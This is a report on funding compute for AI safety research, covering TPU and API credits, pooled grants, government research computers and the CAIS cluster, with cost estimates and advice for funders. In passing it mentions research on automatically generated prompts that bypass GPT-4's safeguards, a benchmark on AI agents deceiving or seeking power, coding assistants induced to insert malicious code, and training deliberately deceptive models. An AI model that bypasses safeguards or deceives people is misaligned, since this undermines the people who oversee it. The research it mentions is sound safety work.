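The difficulties of using TPUs depend on the research. Before a program runs on a TPU, a compiler turns it into a fixed series of operations on data of a fixed size. This works well for a training run that repeats the same step for days. But an interpretability researcher may want to stop a model halfway, change some activations, run the rest, then try something different. Each change to the program can require recompiling, which can take minutes for a large model.

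Other code is specific to NVIDIA chips and won't run without changes, including some of the tools that make models run faster or use less memory. A team that has spent years collecting such tools may have to give up several.

Memory is another limit. A v6e TPU chip has only 32 GB, so a model with 70 billion weights, which fits on two H100s, needs at least five v6e chips. The largest TPU systems also spread one job over many host computers, which must all run the program at the same time.

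PyTorch support on TPUs is improving. TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch programs natively on TPUs, was open source by early November 2026, according to a post on Google's developer forum. It is too recent to tell how much existing research code will work without changes. Researchers who write new code in JAX can run it on both TPUs and GPUs, which makes it easier to move off TPUs when the loan ends.

A team gets no results from a 30-day loan if adapting its code takes a month. Researchers can avoid this by testing their code on a TPU in Google Colab, a free service that runs in a web browser, before they apply. TPU loans best suit long, repetitive jobs, such as the 60 fine-tuning runs in the smaller study. GPUs are better for teams that are still changing their experiment every day.

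### API credits from AI companies

AI companies also give researchers free API credits for their own models. As of 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of credits that lasted a year, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program was for people working on AI safety and alignment. These terms change often. Some funders also pass on credits. The UK AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project can offer both cloud and API credits.

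A $1,000 credit would cover the earlier example with 100,000 short queries twice, but only 1% of the version in which each test is a long task.

API credits are worth closer to their face value than cloud credits. A team that wants to study a company's closed model usually can't buy the same queries much more cheaply elsewhere, so a $1,000 credit replaces close to $1,000 of cash. The drawbacks come mostly from the company's control over access. It can retire the model in the middle of a study, and it may limit how many queries a researcher can send each minute. Its usage policy normally still applies, so a researcher who tests harmful requests may have their account suspended unless the company has agreed to the tests in writing.

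### The Alignment Project

A researcher who asks a cloud company for credits has little bargaining power. In the Alignment Project, a public body instead collects credits and cash from many donors and gives them out through one application. The project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and up to £5 million of AWS credits. It isn't clear whether the £15 million included the credits. If it did, up to a third of the original fund could be spent only at AWS.

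The total later reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7%. Reviewers first read a short expression of interest, and each shortlisted applicant then worked with an assigned researcher on a full proposal and budget.

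The funded projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and many of these probably need few GPUs. One team of economists is studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. A Stanford project will test a new training method at what the institute calls meaningful scale. If only 20 of the 60 projects needed AWS, they could have £250,000 of credits each, three times what they would get if all 60 shared the credits equally. A pool lets the organizer move credits to the teams that can use them, which individual vendors can't easily do.

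#### Eligibility and payment

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says researchers at universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. But *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, also from the institute, required the applicant to be an academic institution, a registered nonprofit or a company, so someone working alone would have needed a host organization.

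The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. A team renting the Lambda server from the earlier example would be about $46,000 out of pocket if the institute took a month to check each report and pay. Credits avoid this because the grantee never pays for the GPU time. This may be the best reason to include credits in a program that pays in arrears, and such a program should give them first to the grantees with the least cash.

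#### The second round

In February 2026, the UK government announced that a second round was "due to open this summer" (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). It didn't open, and by mid-August the institute thought a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programs.

The first round also seems to have taken longer than planned. The institute aimed to make decisions by November 19, 2025, and announced the grants three months later, though it may have told applicants earlier. The Alignment Project is therefore useful to funders as a model, but not as a current source of credits for their grantees.

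### The Huang Foundation's gift

A charitable foundation run by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, has agreed to buy GPU time from CoreWeave and give it to universities and other nonprofit research institutes. The arrangement became public in May 2026 because NVIDIA had to disclose it as a transaction involving its chief executive. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the foundation has donated $108.3 million of GPU time so far. The donations are for open science and AI research in general, and the disclosure doesn't name any recipients or describe a way to apply.

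The number of GPU-hours depends on the hourly price the foundation paid, which isn't public. At CoreWeave's list price of $6.16, $108.3 million would buy about 17.6 million GPU-hours, enough to run 2,000 H100s for a year. At the April 2026 contract price of $2.40, it would buy about 45 million, enough to run 5,150 for a year. Even 2,000 H100s would be almost eight times as many GPUs as the CAIS cluster has, and the H100 is a newer chip.

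This gift differs from vendor credits because the foundation is paying for the compute, but NVIDIA also benefits. CoreWeave rents out NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA invested $2 billion in it earlier in 2026, becoming its second-largest shareholder at the time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Huang Foundation Donates $108M CoreWeave Compute for AI Research*. Cherney, of Reuters, called the gift another form of support from NVIDIA to CoreWeave. The foundation also owns about 58.7 million NVIDIA shares, worth roughly $9 billion at the June 2025 price in the same annual report. NVIDIA plans to give some recipients free engineering help, which it already offers to developers who use its chips.

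None of this makes the GPU time less useful to researchers. Other donors could also buy GPU hours in bulk from one provider and give them away. Choosing the provider through an open competition would address the concern about who benefits and might get a better price.

### What to ask a vendor for

A funder that speaks for 20 research teams can ask for better terms than any one team could get. These are the most useful:

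1. **GPU-hours instead of dollars.** A promise of a fixed number of hours on a named chip protects grantees from price rises like the one at AWS between August and October 2026.
2. **Guaranteed capacity.** The agreement should give the type of GPU, how many a team can use at once, whether they are linked, and the dates.
3. **A separate expiry date for each team.** The year should start when the team first uses the credit, with an extension agreed in advance.
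4. **Coverage of everything the project needs.** This includes storage, networking, prepaid blocks of GPU time and the cost of taking data out at the end.
5. **A hard stop when the credit runs out.** Otherwise a forgotten job can start charging the researcher's credit card.
6. **One billing account that the funder or a partner manages.** Students without a credit card can then take part, and the funder can see how much each team has used.
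7. **Permission to move unused credit between teams.** Some projects will finish early or never start.
8. **Freedom to publish.** The vendor can ask for an acknowledgment and early notice of security flaws, but it shouldn't approve papers or see results first in other cases.

Vendors won't agree to everything, especially in a shortage, so I would prioritize guaranteed capacity. A poor price might reduce the value of a credit by a third, but a credit is worthless if no GPUs are available. A vendor that refuses to reserve H100s may still agree to reserve A100s, which are enough for most of the smaller projects described earlier.

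### Relying on the companies under study

Some of the companies that donate compute also build the AI systems that safety researchers study. A team that depends on Google's TPUs or OpenAI's credits may hesitate to publish something embarrassing about its donor. The donor can also decline to renew the credits, or choose projects that are unlikely to cause it trouble. Outsiders might never notice this, because the critical projects would not exist.

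The concern also applies to pooled funds such as the Alignment Project. OpenAI provided about a fifth of its £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also belong to the coalition. The application guidance allowed each funder to review and score proposals by its own criteria. This gave the companies an opportunity to influence which projects got money, though it doesn't mean that any of them blocked a critical proposal.

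Defenders of these arrangements argue that companies have their own reasons to support outside work, and that there would be less of it without their contributions. When OpenAI joined the project, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, said the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. The project also put a government institute between the companies and the researchers, and a panel reviewed the full proposals. That is probably better than a researcher asking a company directly for credits and hoping for more the following year.

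Researchers who study a closed model through its API need the company's permission even if they pay for their queries, because the company can close a paying customer's account too. But paying customers don't have to describe their project in an application or ask for a renewal. Studies that use short queries are also cheap enough that a funder could easily pay for them and avoid the appearance of a conflict. The choice is harder for the $100,000 study with long tasks, which may only be possible if credits cover part of the cost.

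The objection is much weaker for research on open-weight models. Once a team has downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, and the team can run them on any cloud. If AWS stopped giving credits to a team studying Llama, the team would lose money and time but could move to Lambda and still finish the study.

Given these differences, a funder should pay cash for evaluations of a company's own models whenever it can, and use credits mainly for work on open-weight models. It should also ask grantees to disclose any credits in their papers, and set aside enough cash to repeat the most important experiment elsewhere. For the smaller fine-tuning study, repeating the 600 GPU-hours of final runs and tests would cost about $2,400 at Lambda.

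## Using government research computers instead

Governments in the US, the UK and the EU run large research computers, and most are free for researchers. A funder wastes part of a grant when it pays for GPU time the grantee could have had free. But there are rules about who can apply and what a team must publish, and many safety researchers don't meet them. Most funders should get eligible grantees to apply for public compute, and use their own money for small jobs and for grantees whose applications are delayed or rejected.

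| Scheme | Size | Who can apply | Typical award | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | about 1,360 H100-class GPUs on federally supported systems, plus older chips and company donations | US-based researchers and educators | no fixed limit, used within 12 months | free |
| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | 5,448 GPUs on Isambard-AI, about 1,000 on Dawn at launch | UK-based researchers and companies | up to 10,000 GPU-hours on one route | free |
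| EU AI Factories | 19 sites by late 2025 | mainly start-ups and smaller companies | about 5,000 to over 50,000 GPU-hours | free |
| Empire AI, New York | 480 GPUs | faculty at nine institutions | 2,000 units at first (Columbia) | $0.50 a unit |

### The US National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on federally supported computers around the country and access to services that companies donate. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center for NAIRR. The money is mostly for a single application portal, user support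 and coordination, so it won't add many GPUs.

The table's H100-class total is the sum of five systems listed in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026). The slides also list about 870 A100s. CSET once estimated that the pilot's hardware was equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s, but NAIRR projects share these machines with other users. CSET counted only about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours for NAIRR projects, which 5,000 H100s would supply in four weeks.

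The company donations are less dependable. By January 2026, AWS, Google and NVIDIA had paused their cloud contributions, while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park still took part. Anthropic and OpenAI offered access to their models.

A request takes no more than three pages, and applicants can send one at any time:

1. At least two reviewers read each request, in a cycle that runs roughly monthly.
2. A committee with a representative from every provider matches the approved projects to machines. It may cut the amount or offer a different machine.
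3. Applicants hear the result within three months.
4. Setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks.

The team then has 12 months to use its allocation. A newer option, the Start-Up allocation, gives a team up to three months on one machine to test its code. The application is an online form with an optional one-page document, and reviewers answer within two weeks.

Awards can be large. NVIDIA describes a chemistry team that got a 40-GPU cluster through NAIRR and used another 200,000 GPU-hours on a government supercomputer. The NAIRR pilot's 2024 FAQ set no upper limit on requests.

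Both nonprofits and universities can apply, but Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* says reviewers won't consider requests from personal email addresses. Everyone on the project has to work through an eligible US-based organization, though most of the machines don't require citizenship. Applicants who ask only for government machines can also hide their request from the companies involved, so a team studying OpenAI's or Google's models can get compute without showing them its plans, which is hard to arrange with vendor credits.

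### The British and European machines

The UK's AI Research Resource has two main computers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining an H100-generation GPU with an Arm processor. Dawn, at Cambridge, launched with about 1,000 Intel GPUs. The award mentioned earlier, of up to 10,000 GPU-hours, is worth up to about $39,900 at Lambda's price, enough to cover the smaller fine-tuning study seven times.

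Isambard-AI could in principle supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, enough for thousands of requests of that size. The three-month deadline and the rule that applicants must be based in the UK are more likely to be constraints than capacity.

The EU's AI Factories are supercomputing centers with support staff attached. EuroHPC, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, had selected 19 of them by October 2025. They exist mainly to help European start-ups and smaller companies build AI products. When EuroHPC opened them to companies in 2025, it offered three sizes of award:

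- **Playground**, for beginners, gave up to about 5,000 GPU-hours.
- **Fast Lane** gave experienced users up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months.
- **Large Scale** was for bigger requests, which could run for up to a year.

A Fast Lane award is worth about $200,000 at Lambda's price, as much as the entire grant in the earlier university example. Few safety teams can get one, because academics apply through separate EuroHPC calls and a safety nonprofit would need to check whether it counts as a small company. The hardware also varies by system. LUMI, in Finland, uses AMD GPUs, while JUPITER, in Germany, uses the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI.

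### Empire AI

Empire AI is a consortium of nine research institutions in New York State, with funding from the state, the Simons Foundation and the Secunda Family Foundation. Its first system has 192 H100 and H200 GPUs, and its second has 288 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. According to Columbia University's *Empire AI*, each institution gets 700,000 service units a year. An hour on an older GPU uses one unit, and an hour on a B200 uses two. A Columbia project can initially request up to 2,000 units, and reviewers consider requests for more case by case.

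A unit costs $0.50, and Columbia pays half of that for its own researchers. The smaller fine-tuning study would use 1,350 units, so a Columbia professor would pay about $340 for GPU time that costs $4,580 at the median rental price. The interpretability study would use 900 units for GPUs and about 615 for six months of storage, so the professor would pay about $380 instead of $4,890. Either study fits within the first award.

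The larger fine-tuning study would need 13,500 units, almost seven times the first award and about 2% of Columbia's share for the year. It would cost the professor about $3,400, compared with $81,000 at AWS. A team that runs out of units can keep working in a free queue, but other users' jobs can interrupt theirs.

Columbia accepts proposals only from people with full-time appointments that allow them to lead research projects, so a PhD student or postdoc needs a professor to submit one. The machines also can't yet hold sensitive data. In November 2026, New York's governor broke ground on Empire AI's permanent home in Buffalo, which the state expects to finish in early 2028.

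### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded service at Northeastern University in Boston, lets researchers see and change the activations of large open-weight models without renting the GPUs to hold them. NDIF keeps the models loaded on its own GPUs, and many researchers share each copy.

The researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary laptop with NNsight, the project's free software library. The experiment might record the activations at layer 40 for a set of prompts, or replace them with activations from a different prompt and check whether the answer changes. NNsight sends the instructions to NDIF, which runs them on the loaded model and returns only the numbers the researcher asked to keep.

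Sharing a copy of a model matters most for the largest ones. The biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each, so it needs two H100 servers. Sharing a copy is free for the researcher, while renting those servers from Lambda as a linked cluster would cost about $64,000 for 30 days, even if the researcher used the model for only an hour a day.

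NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes NDIF as using NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois. NDIF therefore depends partly on machines it shares with other researchers.

NDIF can't replace a GPU budget for most other work. Researchers can use only the models it hosts, and they need their own GPUs to fine-tune a model. Even in the interpretability study, NDIF would suit only some steps. With a model of 70 billion weights, editing activations and testing the answers takes 1,500 of the 4,680 GPU-hours, and NDIF could do most of that. It is less suited to the recordings, which come to about 25 terabytes and would take more than two days to download at a gigabit a second. The small networks would still need GPUs near the data.

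Public and private funding complement each other at NDIF. NSF pays for the shared service, and Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern $562,128 over two years for the interpretability research of David Bau, who leads NDIF. The Open Philanthropy grant could pay for researchers.

### How much goes to safety research

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI," a phrase from the Biden executive order that led to the pilot. The first round gave computing time to 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) reported that their topics included the safety and security of language models, but also mapping permafrost and identifying crop pests.

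The priority has since weakened, at least in writing. Argonne's copy of the May 2024 call listed AI safety as one of five subject areas. The January 2026 list that Dahan and colleagues show doesn't mention safety, but it includes work to "improve AI interpretability, security and trust." Many safety projects fit that description, and applicants should probably use those words.

Nobody seems to have published a count of NAIRR's safety awards. NSF's two-year review highlights five projects, two of which are relevant to safety: NDIF and a study of whether attackers can make coding assistants insert malicious code. But NSF chose those examples to show a range of work, so they are weak evidence of the total.

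Safety papers made up about 6% of those accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2025. As a rough guess, the same share of NAIRR's 900 teams and educators would be about 55 working on safety, with about 200,000 of the 3.3 million hours that CSET counted. The real share could be lower, because NAIRR serves all of science, or higher, because the first call favored safety. CSET's count is from early in the pilot, but even if the hours had grown fivefold since then, safety would be getting about a million a year at most, compared with the 2.2 million that the CAIS cluster's 256 A100s can supply.

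NAIRR publishes the project and lead researcher for every award, so a funder could replace this guess with a real count in a few days by reading the abstracts. The count would be worth doing before relying on NAIRR for a whole portfolio.

There is even less information about safety research on the UK machines and Empire AI. In 2023, the British government promised the team that became the AI Security Institute priority access to the UK machines, so some of that compute supports safety work inside government. Empire AI says its purpose is safe, equitable and responsible AI research. It had more than 120 active projects when Columbia last updated its figure. Columbia's examples of project types include generative AI and scientific discovery but not safety.

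### Can public compute replace a funder's?

University teams in the right country have a strong case for using government research computers instead of compute supplied by a funder. An approved project pays little or nothing and loses none of its award to overhead. Getting access isn't necessarily slower than getting a grant. NAIRR can take about 16 weeks from request to first login, compared with about five and a half months from first contact to payment under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

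Applicants also seem to have good odds of approval. By about spring 2025, the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way, or up to 58% of requests. By comparison, the Alignment Project funded about 7% of its applicants. Some of NAIRR's other requests were probably still under review, which would make its true approval rate higher. However, approved projects can get fewer hours than they asked for.

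Public compute also leaves funders more money for salaries, which governments may now be less willing to pay. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) reports that NSF cut the expected number of new graduate fellowships from nearly 2,600 to 1,500 while expanding access to compute. Granted sells help with grant applications, so it has an interest in making free compute sound attractive, but the argument holds anyway because a foundation can pay for a research engineer, while a NAIRR allocation can't be spent on salaries.

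The most serious objection is that many safety researchers can't apply. OpenMined's *One Year In* cites figures from NAIRR's first annual meeting showing that 69% of requests came from the most research-intensive universities and only 5% from nonprofits. Much safety research is done by small nonprofits, people on short fellowships and people working alone. Someone in Berlin with a personal email address and a six-month grant, for example, can't use NAIRR, the UK route or Empire AI.

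Demand also far exceeds supply. Researchers had asked NAIRR for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by that meeting, about 30 times the hours CSET counted. The two figures cover different dates, and a few very large requests probably account for much of the gap. The average across about 600 requests was more than 160,000 GPU-hours, so the 13,500 hours in the larger fine-tuning study would be a modest request. A safety team that succeeds takes hours from some other scientist, who may be studying cancer or crops, though a safety funder may be happy with that trade.

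Timing causes problems that aren't reflected in the price. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to apply only when they are ready to use the machine immediately, which is awkward for a team that is still hiring. Three months is also too long to wait for the result of an application when a reviewer asks for more experiments, so a team should keep some cash for those experiments.

Teams may have to adapt their software to unfamiliar hardware. Two of the five systems in NAIRR's H100-class total, DeltaAI and Vista, have more than three-quarters of the GPUs in that total. They use the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI, which have Arm processors. Software compiled for ordinary Intel or AMD processors won't run on them, and finding or building Arm versions of every package can take a small team weeks. The same setup should then mostly work across DeltaAI, Vista, Isambard-AI and JUPITER. Dawn's Intel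 GPUs and LUMI's AMD GPUs are harder to use because a lot of machine learning code is written for NVIDIA GPUs.

NAIRR requires projects to make their research products openly available, which is a particular problem for some safety work. Most safety researchers want to publish anyway, but a team that trains a model to behave deceptively, or develops a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards, may have good reasons not to release the weights or code. Before it starts, such a team should either arrange private compute or get a written answer from NAIRR on whether it can withhold them.

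Finally, public programs depend on politics. NSF planned NAIRR as a two-year pilot, and Granted says nothing was promised after January 2026. The program survived, and the five-year award makes it look much safer. But MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that the pilot still had no permanent status, so Granted's headline goes too far in calling it permanent. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR formally. The uncertainty poses little risk to a 12-month project that already has its allocation, but a funder planning its compute for the next five years shouldn't assume that NAIRR will stay the same size or keep accepting safety projects.

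Public compute can replace much of the GPU budget for planned, publishable projects at eligible universities. Private funders are most useful for independent researchers, sensitive experiments and urgent work, where public compute can't replace their money.

### What a funder should do

**A full application isn't worthwhile for small jobs.** Writing a good three-page request with timing tests might take an engineer a week, which costs about $3,000. With a 58% chance of success, it pays off only if the compute is worth more than about $5,200. The smaller fine-tuning study costs $5,050 in total, so the funder should pay for it directly. A Start-Up request takes much less work and may still be worthwhile.

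It is best to check who can apply before the grant starts. A nonprofit without a suitable host can sometimes work with a university professor who applies as the lead researcher. The professor has to be a real collaborator, because reviewers consider whether the team has the experience to do the work.

An applicant who applies to NAIRR in the same week they send the funder a full proposal will often hear back from both at about the same time. The funder can then take the NAIRR award into account when setting the compute budget. This works best for teams that are already in place, because the applicant has to be ready to start.

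A safety funder can pay for a team's application for time on a government computer. Dahan and colleagues say common mistakes in these applications include leaving out the calculations behind the request and writing it like an ordinary grant proposal. The GPU-hour estimate that the team gives the funder should therefore also work for the application. The team can use a Start-Up allocation to time a short run on the machine it wants, then put the measured speed in the full request.

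Funders could pay for one engineer who knows the GH200 systems to set up working software for many grantees. If the engineer cost $150,000 a year, moving two projects the size of the larger fine-tuning study from Lambda's linked servers to public machines would save enough to cover that. This may be the best use of philanthropic money here, because few small teams can justify hiring such an engineer themselves.

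A quick grant of a few thousand dollars from BlueDot or Manifund could keep a team working during the months before a public allocation arrives. For example, the pilots and failed runs in the smaller fine-tuning study take 600 GPU-hours, which cost about $2,400 at Lambda.

**The funder should promise to pay if the application fails.** Otherwise, the grantee bears the risk of a rejection that has nothing to do with the quality of its safety research. Suppose ten teams each need to run the larger fine-tuning study, which costs about $75,000 on Lambda's cluster. Paying for all ten would cost $750,000, but if 42% of the requests fail, the expected cost of the promise is about $315,000. The funder should reserve somewhat more than that, since more than four of the ten could fail, and can give the rest to other projects.

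**A safety funder could buy a share of a public machine.** The Simons and Secunda foundations, for example, helped pay for Empire AI. NSF is spending $100 million on up to ten state and regional AI hubs. It pays for coordination, training and courses, while universities, companies, state governments and philanthropies pool money for the computers. The deadline for proposals was November 4, 2026, according to Granted, but hubs that win awards will probably still need donors for hardware. A funder that contributes should ask for a fixed share of GPU-hours for safety projects, with access for nonprofits and students, and get both written into the contract before paying.

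## Shared clusters run by nonprofits

A nonprofit that runs its own cluster can admit people whom government programs turn away, such as researchers who work in an ineligible country. The best-documented example in AI safety is the cluster that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco opened in February 2023. CAIS lists 16 professors among the people it supports. Four of them work in Britain, Switzerland, Germany and South Korea, so they couldn't apply to the US government's NAIRR program from their own universities.

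### The CAIS cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) rents 32 servers from Oracle's cloud, each with eight A100s, for a total of 256 GPUs, according to its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Each GPU has 80 GB of memory and can exchange data with other servers at 25 gigabytes a second. That is half the speed of the H100's InfiniBand port but enough to run one job across several servers.

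Two of these servers together have 1,280 GB of GPU memory, enough for the larger fine-tuning study, which needs 1,120 GB. An A100 has about a third of the peak speed of an H100, so the study would take roughly 40,500 A100-hours, just under 2% of the cluster's annual capacity.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has published two sets of totals in its newsletter, one in *AISN #28* (2023) and the other in *AISN #45* (2024).

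| | November 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, cumulative | about 200 | about 350 |
| Papers, cumulative | 32 | 109 |
| Projects | 63 | not given |
| Citations | not given | over 4,000 |

WEKA reports that the cluster grew from about 30 users to over 200, but the larger number is probably a count of accounts, while the 30 were researchers using the cluster at any given time. WEKA describes both figures as averages, but 200 people working at once would have had little more than one GPU each, and CAIS had given accounts to only about 200 people by late 2023.

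Researchers have used the cluster to find a way to automatically generate prompts that bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models, and to build a benchmark that measures whether AI agents deceive people or seek power. Another paper that used the cluster, on the trustworthiness of GPT models, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers also used the cluster to detect Android malware and find flaws in source code, which is closer to ordinary computer security.

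CAIS reported spending $2.8 million on the cluster program in its 2023 tax filing and counted 36 papers published or under review, according to *Center for AI Safety Inc* in Impala's nonprofit database. That is about $78,000 per paper. Users produced 77 new papers in 2024, so if the program cost the same that year, the figure fell to about $36,000. Neither figure includes most of the researchers' salaries, and the cluster may have run anywhere from one to all of the experiments in a given paper.

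### How the storage failed

CAIS started with Oracle's standard file storage because it was easy to set up. A typical training set consists of millions of small files, and a program has to look up where each one is before it can read it. When many researchers trained models at the same time, the storage system couldn't keep up with the lookups, and the GPUs had to wait for data.

CAIS also had no limits on how much each person could store. One researcher unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data during a training run. When staff investigated, they found several people keeping their own copies of the same datasets. At the bulk storage price used earlier, $25 per terabyte per month, 50 terabytes would cost $1,250 a month, and more on fast disks.

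CAIS staff considered Lustre, an open-source file system, but thought it would be too much work to run. They chose WEKA's software, which joins the disks inside the GPU servers into one shared file system. CAIS was already paying for those disks, and about 70% of the space was unused. Each server has 27.2 terabytes, so 32 servers provide the 870 terabytes that CAIS now gives as its total.

WEKA says the switch cut CAIS's cloud storage bill by 90%. CAIS had to buy a software license, whose price WEKA doesn't give, so the net saving was smaller. The quotas and shared copies of data would have helped with any vendor's product.

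Each user now gets 500 GB of storage by default. If all 350 researchers filled that allowance, they would use 175 TB, about a fifth of the total. CAIS also keeps one shared copy each of popular open models. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB, so 350 private copies would fill 49 TB.

The default storage allowance is too small for some safety work. The recordings in the smaller interpretability study take up 12.3 terabytes, 25 times the allowance, so that team would have to ask for more. CAIS usually answers such requests within two or three days.

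### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy was CAIS's main early funder. It made three general support grants in a year.

| Date | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | general support |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | general support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | exit grant |
| Total | $11,052,288 | |

CAIS could spend these general support grants on any of its work, including advocacy and its own research, so they don't show how much Open Philanthropy paid toward the cluster. Open Philanthropy awarded the first grant three months before the cluster opened, and that money plausibly helped start it.

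An exit grant is a final payment that gives an organization time to find other donors. Open Philanthropy described this one as about a year of operational support and gave no reason for ending its funding. The amount was two-thirds of what the cluster program cost in 2023, so it couldn't have paid for the cluster and the rest of CAIS for a year.

CAIS depended heavily on this one source. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which collects tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million of that, or 71%, which matches the first two grants in the table to the dollar. The exit grant doesn't appear under Good Ventures' name. If it came through another body, Open Philanthropy's share was higher.

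CAIS found other funding. For the 2024 filing year, Impala lists CAIS's revenue as $10.2 million, with no single funder supplying half. The recorded donors include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for private donors, and OpenAI's nonprofit, which gave $333,333.

### How access narrowed

The cluster stayed open after the exit grant, but CAIS let in fewer outside researchers. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences offered computing support from CAIS to the 27 projects it had just funded (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). By September 2025, CAIS was taking new outside applications only from researchers with Schmidt Sciences safety grants. CAIS still listed the cluster's size as 256 A100s.

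A May 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page reportedly listed only 80 A100s and no longer invited outside applications. If that is right, the cluster had lost more than two-thirds of its GPUs. CAIS had cited limited capacity on its earlier application form, but that wouldn't explain why the capacity shrank. The CAIS home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still featured the cluster as a program in November 2026. A funder who wants to send grantees there should first ask CAIS how many GPUs the cluster has and who can use them.

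Schmidt Sciences may also need CAIS less now that applicants can request time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. In its 2026 call, part of which Granted AI reproduces, it also offered help from software engineers, whom small labs often lack.

### One Berkeley lab, two grants

A shared cluster can also serve just a few groups. Open Philanthropy has paid twice for compute for Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, using a different route each time. Details of the first grant come from Open Philanthropy, and details of the second come from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*.

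| | March 2022 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Hofvarpnir Studios | UC Berkeley |
| Amount over three years | $1,443,540 | $2,587,634 |
| Average per year | $481,000 | $863,000 |
| Purpose | create and maintain a cluster | purchase compute |
| Users | Steinhardt's lab and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Steinhardt, his graduate students and Berkeley affiliates |

The second grant arrived about two months after the first would have run out, so it looks like a replacement. Open Philanthropy doesn't explain why it changed how it funded the compute, and the change alone isn't evidence that Hofvarpnir did a bad job. Neither grant description gives the number of GPUs, so it's impossible to compare what the lab got for the money.

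The two routes differ mainly in who does the work. Hofvarpnir had to set up the machines and keep them running. When a university receives the money, the lab usually has to choose a seller, get the university to approve the purchase and maintain the software itself. Berkeley could also take up to $235,000 in overhead under Open Philanthropy's 10% cap.

However, a separate operator is expensive at this size. An engineer paid $150,000 a year would have used 31% of the 2022 grant, compared with 17% of the 2025 grant and about 5% of what CAIS spent on its cluster in 2023. A lab that can get help from its department's technical staff would probably be better off receiving the money directly.

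The grant to Berkeley could cover servers or rented time. If the lab rents, the amount of compute it gets will depend on changing prices. After overhead, the 2025 grant leaves about $784,000 a year, which would have rented 46 H100s on a one-year contract in spring 2025. At April 2026 prices, the same money would rent 37. A funder that pays for compute this way over three years should either let the lab sign a longer contract or expect its capacity to change each year.

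### The case for pooling

Steven Basart of CAIS argues for shared clusters mostly on cost. He told WEKA he would rather have many researchers share the cost of one cluster than have each spend millions on their own. WEKA adds that universities often lack the space and power for a new cluster, and that few researchers have the skills to run one.

"Millions" is too high for many projects, since the smaller studies described earlier each cost about $5,000 in rented GPU time. Basart's argument is stronger for work that needs linked servers. Two new eight-GPU H100 servers would have cost $600,000 to $760,000 in 2023, and a team that needs them for only a few weeks a year can't justify buying them.

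The benefit of pooling the CAIS cluster also depends heavily on teams being busy at different times. If the cluster had been divided equally among the 63 projects of 2023, each would have had four A100s, no more GPUs than the typical academic in the 2024 survey could already use. Sharing lets a team use 32 for a few days instead.

Users of a shared cluster also share its staff, who install the software once for everyone, keep the popular models up to date and answer questions in a Slack channel. A student with a cloud account has to do this work alone and pays for GPUs while learning how.

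CAIS also surveyed its users in 2023. Of the labs that responded, 70% said their project wouldn't have been possible in its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their research. CAIS didn't publish the number of responses, and users have a reason to praise a cluster that gives them free GPUs. Some of the 70% could also have run the same study on a smaller model. The survey is decent evidence that the cluster changed what people did, but it doesn't show that the papers were better than those the same money would have produced as cash grants.

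### The case against

In September 2025, CAIS was still offering A100s, a chip released in 2020. About 85 H100s would match the peak speed of all 256 A100s but would have only a third of the memory, so fewer people could keep a model loaded at the same time. Many safety experiments need memory more than speed, so a cluster of old chips can remain useful for years. It is a worse fit for teams that train large models, who would wait about three times as long for each result as on the same number of H100s.

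Renting should make upgrades easier, because the operator can return the old chips when the contract ends. Until then, it has to keep paying for them, just as an owner has to keep using the chips it bought.

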